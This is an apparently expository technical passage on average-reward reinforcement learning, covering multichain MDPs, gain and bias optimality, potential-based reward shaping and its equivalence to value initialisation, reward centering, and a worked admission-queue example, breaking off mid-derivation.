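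In general, the gain from a transient state is the average of the gains of the recurrent classes, weighted by the probability of ending in each. If a third door led to the better room with probability 0.9 and to the other with probability 0.1, its gain would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. The rewards in the hall don't appear in this formula, but the agent's choice there determines the probabilities. Methods that improve a policy by small adjustments therefore have to account for the effect of choices in transient states. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) bases its adjustments on two measures of how often the policy visits states, one for recurrent states and one for transient states.

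Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, describe the agent's task as two subproblems. One is to reach the best region that the agent can stay in, and the other is to perform well once there. Each has its own optimality equation. The equation for the first is

g(s) = max over a of E g(s′), for every state s,

where g(s) is the best gain from s. It contains no rewards apart from their effect on g. The second is the average-reward optimality equation from earlier, with g(s) in place of g and only the actions that attain the maximum in the first equation allowed. If the best gain is the same from every state, as in unichain and communicating models, every action attains the first maximum and only the second equation matters.

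An action that fails to attain the first maximum lowers the best gain still available, on average. Zurek and Chen show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each such action lowers this gain by at least Δ on average, no policy can take these actions more than 1/Δ times on average. This is because the best available gain starts at 1 or less, cannot fall below 0 and never rises on average. If Δ = 0.1, an agent can make at most 10 such mistakes on average, but each one permanently lowers the best gain it can expect.

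In a unichain model, a policy's actions in its transient states do not affect its gain either. If those actions change but the actions in its recurrent class stay the same, the process still cannot leave that class, so the class is still recurrent. The new policy can have only one recurrent class because the model is unichain, so the process still ends up in that class from every starting state, and the gain is the same.

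Checking whether a large model has this property can be hard. Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson (2015), in *Optimal Nudging*, report that Tsitsiklis proved the general problem NP-hard in 2007, and that Feinberg and Yang showed in 2008 that an efficient test exists if some state is recurrent under every policy. A warehouse that always eventually runs out of stock, whatever the ordering rule, has such a state.

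### How large a lasting change the best policies can survive

Even a permanent reward change can leave the gain-optimal policies ahead of all others in gain if it is small enough. In a unichain model, suppose the best deterministic policies have gain g and every other deterministic policy has gain at most g − δ. If a change moves every policy's gain by less than δ/2, the best policies still have gains above g − δ/2, while the others have gains below (g − δ) + δ/2 = g − δ/2.

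The change may still break ties among the best policies. If two policies have gain 1 and a third has gain 0.8, raising one of the first two gains by 0.05 makes that policy the only optimal one. But every policy that is optimal after the change was also optimal before it.

The same is true of randomised policies. In a unichain model, a randomised policy's gain is a weighted average of deterministic policies' gains, so a randomised policy is optimal after the reward change only if all the deterministic policies in the average are optimal too. The reward change can still alter the order of the suboptimal policies.

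The limit of δ/2 cannot be raised in general, because lowering the best gain by δ/2 and raising the second-best by δ/2 produces a tie. But shifting every policy's gain by the same amount does not change their ranking, so it is enough for the largest and smallest changes in gain to differ by less than δ. The linear program described earlier computes both changes.

In the three-state example, the altered change raises only the long loop's gain, by 1/3. If the original reward is 1 for the move from 2 to 1 and 0 for every other move, the short loop has gain 1/2 and the long loop has gain 0. This gap of 1/2 is larger than 1/3, so the short loop still has the higher gain after the change, 1/2 compared with 1/3. With the earlier reward of 1/2 for that move, the gap was only 1/4, so the change gave the long loop the higher gain.

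A cruder test avoids solving a linear program. Each gain changes by a weighted average of the entries d(s,a), so the best policies still have higher gains than the others if the largest and smallest entries differ by less than δ. A designer can also fit a constant and a potential to d and apply the same test to the residuals, which may be much smaller.

Because a finite model has only finitely many deterministic policies, the gap δ is positive unless all policies tie, but it can be very small. A policy's gain falls short of the best by the average gap of its actions in the optimality equation, weighted by how often it takes each one. If a policy's only mistake has a gap of 1 and occurs once every 1,000 steps, its gain falls short by only 0.001. A reward change of a few thousandths could make this policy optimal, even though the mistake is large in the state where it occurs.

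*Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) describes a learning algorithm that deliberately adds an independent random number between 0 and ε/72 to the reward for each state-action pair, where ε is the loss of gain the user will accept. These additions raise each policy's gain by at most ε/72. Alone, they can therefore make a policy look best only if its true gain is within ε/72 of the highest. If ε/72 is smaller than δ, they can only break ties.

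### Potentials without an upper limit

With infinitely many states, a potential can be unbounded, and undiscounted shaping can then change gains. An example is a queue with no length limit, where a job arrives with probability λ at each step and the server finishes a waiting job with probability μ. If λ is greater than μ, the queue grows by λ − μ per step on average. Over T steps, shaping with Φ(n) = n, where n is the number of jobs waiting, adds the final queue length minus the initial one to the total reward. This difference is about (λ − μ)T on average for large T, so shaping adds λ − μ to the gain.

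Suppose λ = 0.5 and the designer can choose between a slow server with μ = 0.4 and a fast one with μ = 0.6. The original reward is 1 per finished job. In the long run, the fast server finishes 0.5 jobs per step, which matches the arrival rate, while the slow server finishes 0.4 and its queue grows by 0.1 per step.

| Reward | Gain with slow server | Gain with fast server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per finished job | 0.4 | 0.5 |
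| The same, shaped with Φ(n) = n | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, shaped with Φ(n) = 2n | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With Φ(n) = n, each arrival earns 1 and each finished job earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent's average reward equals the arrival rate whatever it does. With Φ(n) = 2n, each finished job earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the slow server becomes optimal.

In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2023) prove the general formula for tasks where the agent minimises an average cost. They add ℓ(next state) − ℓ(current state) to the cost, where ℓ is never negative and typically grows with queue length. This raises the average cost by the limit of E[ℓ(state at step T)]/T as T grows, which is zero exactly when the expected value of ℓ grows more slowly than T.

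Reward shaping is used in queueing tasks because agents trained only to keep queues short often let them grow without limit. In one task with two queues, an agent trained without shaping chose to serve an empty queue about 40% of the time. The agent trained with shaping soon stopped doing this.

Pavse and colleagues also show that the optimal policies stay the same if the expected value of ℓ stays bounded under every optimal policy. This is because the added cost is zero for the optimal policies and never negative for the others, so it can only make the others worse. In terms of reward, ℓ corresponds to Φ = −ℓ, so the designer should penalise long queues rather than reward them. With Φ(n) = −n, the gains in the example become 0.3 and 0.5, and the fast server still has the higher gain.

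The condition on the optimal policies is necessary even with this sign. Suppose the original reward ignores finished jobs and only subtracts 0.05 per step for using the fast server. The slow server is then better, with a gain of 0 against −0.05, but it lets the queue grow. Shaping with Φ(n) = −n lowers the slow server's gain to −0.1 and leaves the fast server's at −0.05, so the fast server becomes optimal. The designer may have wanted this result, but the shaping has changed the task.

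Limiting the queue length restores the original result, but only in the long run. A queue that holds at most 1,000 jobs and grows by 0.1 jobs per step takes about 10,000 steps to fill. In a shorter simulation, shaping with Φ(n) = n would look like a permanent bonus of about 0.1 per step.

### What average-reward learners overlook

An agent that maximises gain will accept any one-off penalty in return for any lasting increase in average reward. Suppose a robot can break through a wall, with a penalty of 1,000, to open a route that earns 0.001 more per step. Breaking the wall is gain-optimal, even though the new route takes a million steps to make up for the penalty. If the new route earns exactly as much as the old one, breaking the wall and leaving it alone are both gain-optimal. A learning algorithm's choice between them may then depend on its starting values, noise or how it breaks ties.

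*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* describes an algorithm that provably finds gain-optimal policies. The algorithm divides the model into regions where the agent can stay, estimates the best gain in each, and then decides whether the agent should stay or leave. For this decision, it treats all rewards collected on the way to the agent's final region as zero.

In one example, the agent has to reach an exit to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. The direct route to the exit takes one move and has a reward of −K, while a detour takes two moves and has a total reward of 2. The algorithm may choose the direct route because it is shorter. The agent then collects K + 2 less reward before the exit, but it arrives one step sooner and receives an extra reward of 1, so the net loss is K + 1. Both routes have gain 1, so the direct route is gain optimal however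 large K is. In another example, the agent can stay for a reward of 0 per step or move once, for a reward of either +1 or −1, to a state where the reward is always 0. The algorithm assigns the same value to staying and moving in both cases, so it has no basis for moving when the reward is +1 and staying when it is −1.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) compares a range of average-reward algorithms and finds that several provably produce gain-optimal policies, but none can reliably find those that are also bias-optimal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) reports the same finding and notes that it extends to some dynamic programming algorithms, which compute policies from a known model.

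Finding a bias-optimal policy is difficult because it generally means solving at least two nested optimality equations, as Mahadevan explains in *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* (1996). The paper's algorithm learns a model of the environment and uses it to look for a bias-optimal policy. When tested on a queue where the agent decides which jobs to admit, it used the queue much more efficiently than a method that optimised gain alone. Mahadevan also proposed a version that needs no model, but Dewanto and Gallagher point out that it had no guarantee of convergence.

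Their own method, for unichain models, adjusts a randomised policy to increase its gain until the gain appears to stop improving. It then increases the bias, with a penalty that keeps the gain from falling.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) goes further and gives an algorithm that is guaranteed to converge in any finite model. The algorithm requires the set of possible transitions as input, but not their probabilities. It estimates the optimal bias h, keeps the actions that nearly attain the maximum in the optimality equation, and then finds which of the remaining policies has the highest average of −h. In the two-loop example, both loops attain the maximum, but −h averages 0 around loop A and −1 around loop B, so the last step selects loop A, which is bias-optimal. With sufficiently fine settings, the algorithm eventually produces bias-optimal policies.

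The paper also compares its algorithms on 100 randomly generated multichain models. The algorithm designed only for gain reached the optimal gain from about 96% of states, slightly more than the one designed for bias, but collected much less reward before entering a recurrent class. The algorithm designed for bias came close to an exactly computed bias-optimal policy in the reward it collected before that point.

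## Adding potential-based shaping to an average-reward learner

In a finite model, undiscounted shaping can guide a learning agent without changing any policy's gain. But most learning algorithms try to solve the average-reward optimality equation and choose the actions that attain its maximum, rather than comparing gains directly, so the effect of shaping on that equation matters too.

Shaping doesn't change the gains because, over a run from state s₀ to state s_T, the shaping rewards telescope to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is bounded, so their average per step goes to zero as T grows. In matrix form, a policy's expected shaping reward is PΦ − Φ, and its contribution to the gain is P∗(PΦ − Φ) = P∗Φ − P∗Φ = 0, since P∗P = P∗.

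Shaping does change the bias. A policy with gain g and bias h satisfies g + h = r + Ph. Putting h − Φ into the right-hand side of the equation for the shaped reward gives

r + PΦ − Φ + P(h − Φ) = r + Ph − Φ = g + (h − Φ).

So h − Φ solves the policy's equation after shaping, with the same gain. The bias must also average zero in the long run, so the new bias is h − Φ + P∗Φ. The constant P∗Φ is the policy's average potential. It can differ between policies, so shaping can change which policy is bias-optimal.

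The optimality equation works the same way. If g and h solve it for the original reward, then using h − Φ with the shaped reward gives action a in state s the value

r(s,a) + E Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + E[h(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r(s,a) + E h(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the maximising actions stay the same, as does the gap between them and each other action. Shaping with −Φ undoes the change, so every solution of the shaped equation comes from a solution of the original one. In a unichain model, solutions differ only by a constant, and the Bellman-optimal policies are the same before and after shaping.

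In the two-loop example, let Φ be 3 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. Loop B's rewards change from 0 and 2 to 3 and −1, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would switch from loop A to loop B. But with loop A's bias as h, both actions in state 1 are still worth 1.5, since loop A gives 2 − 0.5 and loop B gives 3 + (1.5 − 3).

The most helpful potential is a solution h of the optimality equation. With Φ = h, every maximising action has an expected shaped reward of g and every other action has less, so the agent can find the best actions from immediate rewards alone. In the two-loop example, using loop A's bias as the potential gives all four moves a shaped reward of 1. A designer rarely knows h, but a rough guess can still reduce how far ahead the agent must learn to look.

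### Shaping as a choice of starting values

R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, keeps a value Q(s,a) for each state-action pair and an estimate ρ of the optimal gain. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. The algorithm computes the error

δ = r − ρ + max over b of Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a),

then adds αδ to Q(s,a) and βδ to ρ, where α and β are small step sizes.

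Versions differ in how they update ρ. University of Edinburgh lecture notes describe Schwartz's method as updating ρ only when the agent has taken an action that currently looks best. Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, update ρ at every step, with β = ηα and η constant. They prove that this version, Differential Q-learning, finds the optimal gain in communicating models if the true action values are unique up to a constant, the step sizes shrink suitably and the agent keeps trying every state-action pair often enough. Shaping doesn't affect these conditions, so the guarantee also covers the shaped task.

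Now compare two learners that experience the same transitions and start with the same ρ. One receives shaped rewards. The other receives the original rewards, but each of its starting values Q(s,a) is higher by Φ(s). Their errors are

- with shaping: r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − ρ + max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a);
- with raised values: r − ρ + max[Q(s′,b) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)].

Because these are equal, both learners change their values and gain estimates by the same amounts. At the next step and every later one, their values therefore still differ by exactly Φ and their gain estimates still agree. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved this result for discounted Q-learning, which has no ρ to keep equal.

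Wiewiora also pointed out that most exploration rules depend only on the differences between action values within a state. Examples are greedy selection, which always takes the best action, ε-greedy, which occasionally takes a random one instead, and softmax, which favours actions with higher values. Adding Φ(s) to all the values in a state doesn't change these differences, so the two learners choose each action with the same probability.

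The table shows one trip round loop B with the same potential as before. The shaped learner starts with all values and ρ at 0, and uses α = 0.1 and β = 0.01.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Error with shaping | Error with raised values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 − 0 + 0 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 0 + 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 2 → 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 − 0.03 + 0.3 − 0 = −0.73 | 2 − 0.03 + 0.3 − 3 = −0.73 |

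The equivalence fails if the learner estimates the gain by averaging the rewards it observes. After the first move, the shaped learner's estimate would rise to 0.03 while the other's stayed at 0. On the second move, the shaped learner's error would be −0.73 and the other's −0.70. If the learners make the same moves, ordinary averages over T steps differ by [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)]/T, which tends to zero as T grows. With a fixed step size β, the difference may not vanish, but it is never more than β times the range of Φ. Even a small difference can lead the learners to choose different actions and see different transitions.

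The algorithm's name is not enough to determine which case applies. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) uses "R-learning" for a method that averages observed rewards.

RVI Q-learning replaces ρ with a quantity computed from the action values, such as the value of one reference state-action pair. Raising all values by Φ would then raise the gain estimate by the potential of the reference state. Subtracting a constant from Φ to make that potential zero prevents this. If the algorithm instead uses the maximum action value, no constant restores the equivalence in general.

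The final action values are determined only up to a constant, as *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) explains for the values of a fixed policy. Wan and colleagues show that in Differential Q-learning this constant depends on the starting values and the starting gain estimate. If a shaped and an unshaped learner start from the same values, the shaped learner's final values equal the unshaped learner's minus Φ(s), plus the average of Φ over all state-action pairs. The constant does not affect which action has the highest value, but because of it the learned values are not biases.

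Good starting values do not remove the algorithm's weaknesses. Mahadevan found that R-learning is sensitive to how the agent explores and can get stuck repeating a suboptimal cycle.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Sometimes a designer has advice about actions, such as "move right here", which a function of the state alone can't express. Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Learning Tasks*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2021, extend shaping to potentials Φ(s,a). Their shaping reward is

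F(s,a,s′) = Φ(s′,a∗) − Φ(s,a),

where a∗ is the optimal action in s′ for the original task. Let Q∗ be the optimal action values of that task. The theorem shows that Q∗ − Φ satisfies a modified optimality equation for the shaped reward, in which the next action is the one that maximises the learned value plus Φ. A learner that finds these values can therefore recover the original optimal policy by adding Φ back and taking the best action in each state.

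The proof uses the fact that shaping does not change the gain of the original optimal policy. When the agent follows this policy, its next action is a∗, so the sum telescopes. For other policies the sum may not telescope, because F adds the potential of the optimal next action and then subtracts the potential of the action the agent actually takes. The shaped task can therefore have a different optimal policy, even in a model with one state and two actions.

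| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 1 |
| Potential Φ | −5 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 + 0 − (−5) = 5 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Q∗ | −1 | 0 |
| Q∗ − Φ | 4 | 0 |
| Q∗ − Φ + Φ | −1 | 0 |

Always taking action 1 is optimal for the shaped reward, with a gain of 5, but its gain in the original task is 0. The values Q∗ − Φ also favour action 1, and the learner chooses the right action only after adding Φ back. If Φ depends only on the state, adding it back doesn't affect the choice, because it changes the values of all actions in a state equally.

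Jiang and colleagues call Q∗ − Φ the unique solution of the modified equation, but it can be unique only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every value raises both sides equally. Adding a constant doesn't change which actions maximise the values, so the recovered policy is the same.

The shaping reward requires the optimal action a∗, which the learner doesn't know, so Jiang and colleagues use the action that currently has the highest learned value plus Φ. For a learner that stores its values in a table, the error then becomes the ordinary R-learning error for the original reward, with "learned value plus Φ" in place of Q. If the agent also chooses its actions by this sum, the method is therefore the same as plain R-learning with each starting value raised by Φ(s,a). Bad advice then affects only the starting values, which later experience can correct.

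*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a related problem in its review of discounted methods. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any reward bonus into a potential that depends on state, action and time. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this can change the optimal policy, and proposed reducing the shaping rewards to zero during training instead. Under the average-reward criterion, a bonus that ends after a fixed number of steps also leaves every policy's gain unchanged, because it adds only a bounded total.

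### Testing good and bad advice

Jiang and colleagues build their potentials from rules written in temporal logic, such as "always keep the human in sight". An algorithm finds the state-action pairs from which the agent has no risk of breaking the rule. These pairs all get the same potential, and the others get lower potentials, which can depend on their distance from the safe pairs.

The experiments compare this kind of shaping with plain R-learning and with "shielding", which blocks any action that the advice rules out. Each task has one version where the advice is right and another where it is misleading.

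In the area-sweeping task, a robot moves around a grid of rooms and receives a reward for finding places that need cleaning. One piece of advice is to stay in the kitchen, which is right if only the kitchen gets dirty but misleading if parts of the corridor do too. Another is to keep a walking human in sight, which is right if dirt appears only where the human is. In the continuing cart-pole task, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step while the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre and its pole is nearly upright. Unlike the usual version, the task does not end when the pole falls, so the agent must swing it back up. The advice here is to keep the cart within a certain distance of the centre, given either correctly as 2.4 units or incorrectly as 2.

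The third task is a 6×6 grid with a reward of 100 for reaching a goal cell, after which the agent moves to a random cell. The advice is to move only down or right. A wall makes this advice wrong, because an agent directly above the wall has to go round it.

| Task | With correct advice | With misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeping, "stay in the kitchen" | Shielding does well at once; shaping soon catches up; both learn much faster than plain R-learning | Shielding starts ahead but never learns to clean the corridor; shaping does |
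| Sweeping, "keep the human in sight" | Shielding does best | Shielding misses the optimal policy; shaping is ahead of plain R-learning early on |
| Cart-pole | Shaping and shielding both do much better than plain R-learning | Both still help, but shaping earns more than shielding |
| 6×6 grid | Shielding does best | Shielding never reaches the highest average reward; shaping still beats plain R-learning |

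The sweeping and grid results are averages over 100 runs. In the human-following task, part of shielding's advantage comes from how the agents explore. The other agents still take some random actions late in training, and losing sight of the human greatly reduces their reward, so their average reward stays below the optimum.

The grid experiment also tests a hand-made potential that depends only on the state and equals minus the distance to the goal. It performed about as well as the potential built from the logical rule, and also beat plain R-learning when the wall was present. The theorem does not cover learning speed, so the evidence that shaping speeds up average-reward learning comes from these experiments, all in small simulated tasks.

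### Constant shifts and reward centering

Adding a constant c to every reward in a continuing task raises every gain by c and leaves every bias unchanged. If the learner's initial estimate ρ is also raised by c, its errors and updates stay the same. Otherwise it has to learn the extra c, but this has little effect on the action values in Differential Q-learning.

Suppose a task has 88 state-action pairs, as in a queueing task that Wan and colleagues use, and η = 1/4. The updates to ρ and to the action values use the same errors, so ρ changes by η times the total change in the action values. If every reward rises by 8, ρ must end up 8 higher than it otherwise would, so the action values end up 32 higher in total, or about 0.36 each. In ordinary discounted Q-learning with γ = 0.99, every value would rise by 8/(1 − 0.99) = 800.

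Reward centering gives discounted learners the same advantage by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from each reward. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that cycles through three states and gives a reward of 3 on one of its moves. At γ = 0.99, the discounted values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Nearly all of each value is the shared term g/(1 − γ) = 100, which a learner has to estimate even though it doesn't help distinguish better states from worse ones. After centering, the values are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, close to the biases of 1, −1 and 0.

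The simplest method subtracts a running average of observed rewards. This average reflects the policy the agent is following, which may not be the policy it is trying to evaluate. In one test, the policy being evaluated had an average reward of 0.25, but the running average settled near 0.5, which was roughly what the agent's own behaviour earned. Naik and colleagues therefore also update the average-reward estimate using the same error that updates the values, as Wan and colleagues do.

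They tested Q-learning with this second method on the queueing task, in 50 runs of 80,000 steps. Without centering, learning got worse as γ approached 1, and the typical size of the values was about 1,434 at γ = 0.999. With centering, the typical size was about 0.5 and performance did not get worse. Adding −8, −4, 4 or 8 to all rewards greatly affected the ordinary learner but hardly affected the centered one.

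*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering on larger problems. In simulated robot control tasks, average improvements in reward per step ranged from about 9% to 158%. These learners used neural networks, which make the average reward less straightforward to estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (2026) reports that updating the estimate from errors averaged over a batch of transitions can become unstable as networks get deeper.

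In an episodic task, adding a constant c to every reward can change the best policy because it changes the total reward by c times the length of the episode. Suppose one route takes five steps and earns 10 in total, and another takes three steps and earns 7. The longer route is better, but subtracting 2 from every reward changes the totals to 0 and 1, which makes the shorter route better. Naik and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. Centering turns every reward into 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to reach the goal.

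If the agent instead restarts immediately after each route, forever, the criterion is reward per step. The five-step route has a gain of 10/5 = 2 and the three-step route has a gain of 7/3, or about 2.33, so the shorter route is already better under the original rewards. Subtracting 2 from every reward lowers both gains by 2 and keeps their order.

Shaping in such a repeating task must treat the restart as a transition too. Suppose the longer route ends at a potential of 4, while the start and the end of the shorter route have potential 0. The restart after the longer route should then have a shaping reward of −4. Without it, each trip along the longer route receives an extra 4, which raises its gain from 2 to 2.8 and makes it look better than the shorter one.

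De Asis and colleagues adapt centering to episodic tasks by treating it as discounted shaping with the constant potential b/(1 − γ), where b is the average-reward estimate. This subtracts b from every reward before the final step. The potential must be zero after the episode ends, so the shaping subtracts b/(1 − γ) from the final reward instead. For a fixed b, this reduces the discounted return of every episode from a given start state by the same amount, however long the episode lasts. For undiscounted tasks, they use a constant potential b, which changes only the final reward.

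They tested the discounted version on a 10×10 grid, with 100 runs for each setting. It learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when every step gave a reward of −1, but about equally fast when the only reward was 1 at the goal. Their explanation is that centering helps more when values differ more across states, because it reduces how far the estimates have to move.

### How the potential affects learning speed

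Two potentials can preserve the same optimal policies but lead to very different learning speeds. Most recent work on how the choice of potential affects learning speed uses discounting, so not all of its results carry over to average-reward learners.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, study how shaping interacts with the agent's initial action values. On a 25×25 grid, with the optimal values as the potential, the agent learned quickly when all its action values started at 0 or 0.01, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. If the values start too high, the agent has to try every action to find out that most are worse than expected, and if they start too low, it may settle for the first action it tries.

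Their remedy is to add a constant to the potential. Under discounting, this shifts the reward on every step that doesn't end the episode. If all action values start at Q₀, the first update raises an action's value only when its shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. With the right shift, the shaped reward exceeds this threshold for moves towards higher potential and no others. In the Mountain Car task, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of −1, only shifts of 0 and 1 led to reliable solutions, and a shift of 1 gave the best policies.

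Adding a constant to Φ does nothing for an average-reward learner, because it cancels in undiscounted shaping. The initial gain estimate ρ₀ can be adjusted instead. If all action values start equal, they cancel in the first temporal-difference error, leaving r + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − ρ₀. The first update therefore raises an action's value only if its shaped reward exceeds ρ₀. If most steps have a reward of −1, setting ρ₀ to −1 makes the first update on those steps raise an action's value when the potential increases and lower it when the potential decreases.

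Discounting causes another difficulty that average-reward learners avoid. Müller and Kudenko note that a small increase in a positive potential can produce a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.99, a move from a potential of 100 to 100.5 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100.5 − 100 = −0.505. Without discounting, the same move gives +0.5.

The scale of the potential matters with or without discounting. Multiplying Φ by 10 makes the initial preferences 10 times as strong, whether they are right or wrong. With a step size of 0.1, removing 90% of the initial error in a state-action pair's value takes about 22 updates, even if the target stays fixed. An error 10 times as large therefore takes about 22 more updates to shrink to the same absolute size.

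*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares different potentials in 160 runs of PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. In one task, the agent has to find the only gap in a line of lava while seeing just a small part of the map. Potentials based on the shortest safe path made learning faster, but potentials based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. The increase in deaths depends on episodes ending, because the potential returns to zero when the agent dies.

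In another test, none of the 20 agents learned the task when they received a bonus for progress towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. Omitting the penalty would be just as serious a mistake in an average-reward task, where an agent could collect the bonus for ever by moving back and forth, like the robot that repeatedly drops its key and picks it up.

In a simpler task without lava, 3 of 10 agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops. A possible cause was the small bonus that discounting adds at every step when potentials are negative. Shifting the potential turned this bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed. Removing the discount factor would eliminate the per-step term, but this result gives little reason to expect that it would prevent the loops.

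Some methods revise the potential during training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own value estimates as the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and slowed learning in others. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving the potential with a model that interprets images and text. Both methods use discounting, and the second relies on Devlin and Kudenko's proof that a changing potential still preserves the optimal policies.

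For average reward, the telescoping argument also works when the potential changes over time, provided that the shaping reward at step t is Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ). The potential added on arriving in a state then equals the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the total shaping reward is again a difference between two potentials. Every policy's gain therefore stays the same as long as the potentials stay within fixed bounds.

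Using the same version of Φ for the current and next states can distort the average reward if the potential never converges. Suppose an agent alternates between two states, and the designer keeps switching their potentials so that the next state always has potential 1 and the current state 0. The agent then earns an extra reward of 1 at every step.

If the potential changes during learning, shaping is also no longer simply equivalent to choosing different starting values, because each change acts like a new adjustment to the learner's current values. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists as an open problem how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning.

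## Checking whether shaping changes the bias-optimal policy

Undiscounted shaping keeps every policy's gain and keeps the Bellman-optimal policies, but it can change which of those policies is bias-optimal. By the earlier calculation, a policy with bias h before shaping has the following bias afterwards:

h′ = h − Φ + P∗Φ.

The formula also holds in multichain models, where the average potential P∗Φ depends on the start state.

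When two policies start from the same state s₀, both lose the same Φ(s₀). The lead of policy A over policy B in bias therefore changes by the difference between their average potentials:

new lead of A = old lead of A + (average potential of A − average potential of B).

Among policies with equal gain, shaping favours those that keep the agent in states with high potential. An agent in such a state has received shaping reward for getting there and has not yet lost it by moving to a state with lower potential. This reward has no effect on the gain, which is averaged over an infinite run, but it is part of the bias.

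### Swapping the two loops

In the two-loop example, let Φ be 0 in state 1, −2 in state 0 and +2 in state 2. The move from 1 to 0 then earns 2 − 2 = 0 and the move back earns 0 + 2 = 2. In the other loop, the move from 1 to 2 earns 0 + 2 = 2 and the move back earns 2 − 2 = 0. Shaping therefore swaps the reward sequences of the two loops.

| | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards from state 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | 0, 2, 0, 2, … |
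| Shaped rewards from state 1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 2, 0, 2, 0, … |
| Gain, before and after | 1 | 1 |
| Average potential | −1 | +1 |
| Original bias at state 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaped bias at state 1 | 0.5 − 0 − 1 = −0.5 | −0.5 − 0 + 1 = +0.5 |

Loop A leads by 1 before shaping and trails by 1 afterwards. If Φ is multiplied by k, loop A's lead is 1 − 2k, so loop A stays bias-optimal when k is below 1/2, and the loops tie when k is 1/2.

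The potential in the earlier learning example, 3 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, also changes the bias-optimal policy. Its average is 0 around loop A and 1.5 around loop B, so loop A's lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.5.

If the potential solves the optimality equation (Φ = h), maximising actions have an expected shaped reward of g and all others have less. Every Bellman-optimal policy therefore has bias 0, and no policy can do better. So the potential that makes the best actions easiest to find also makes every Bellman-optimal policy bias-optimal, including those that had lower bias under the original reward.

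### An admission queue with two optimal limits

A reward change of this kind can be as simple as changing the time of a payment. Schneckenreither tests a learning algorithm on a queue with one server, using parameters from earlier experiments by Mahadevan. Customers arrive at random at an average rate of 5 per unit time, and the server, while busy, completes services at the same average rate. A gatekeeper admits each arriving customer or turns them away. An admitted customer pays 12 on entry and then costs 10 per unit time until the service is complete.

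A control limit of L means admitting a customer only if fewer than L are already in the system. Since arrivals and completions have the same rate, the system has 0, 1, 2, …, L customers for equal shares of the time. It is therefore full 1/(L + 1) of the time and holds L/2 customers on average, so the gain per unit time is 60L/(L + 1) − 5L.

| Limit | Share of arrivals admitted | Payments per unit time | Average number of customers | Holding cost per unit time | Gain |
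|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 30 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 45 | 1.5 | 15 | 30 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 48 | 2 | 20 | 28 |

Limits 2 and 3 tie for the highest gain, but a 1% change in the holding cost breaks the tie. If the cost rises to 10.1, their gains become 29.9 and 29.85, so limit 2 remains optimal but limit 3 does not. If the cost falls by 1%, limit 3 is optimal instead.

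To compare the biases, divide time into steps with an average length of 1/10. Each step brings an arrival or a service completion with equal probability, and a completion has no effect if the queue is empty. With n customers and room for another, the expected reward per step is 12/2 − 10n/10 = 6 − n. The gain of 30 per unit time is 3 per step. Let v(n) be the bias with n customers minus the bias with none. It satisfies

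3 + v(n) = 6 − n + ½v(n + 1) + ½v(n − 1),

where v(0) stands in for v(n − 1) when n = 0. Setting v(0) = 0 and solving one equation at a time gives

- for n = 0: 3 = 6 + ½v(1), so v(1) = −6;
- for n = 1: 3 − 6 = 5 + ½v(2), so v(2) = −16;
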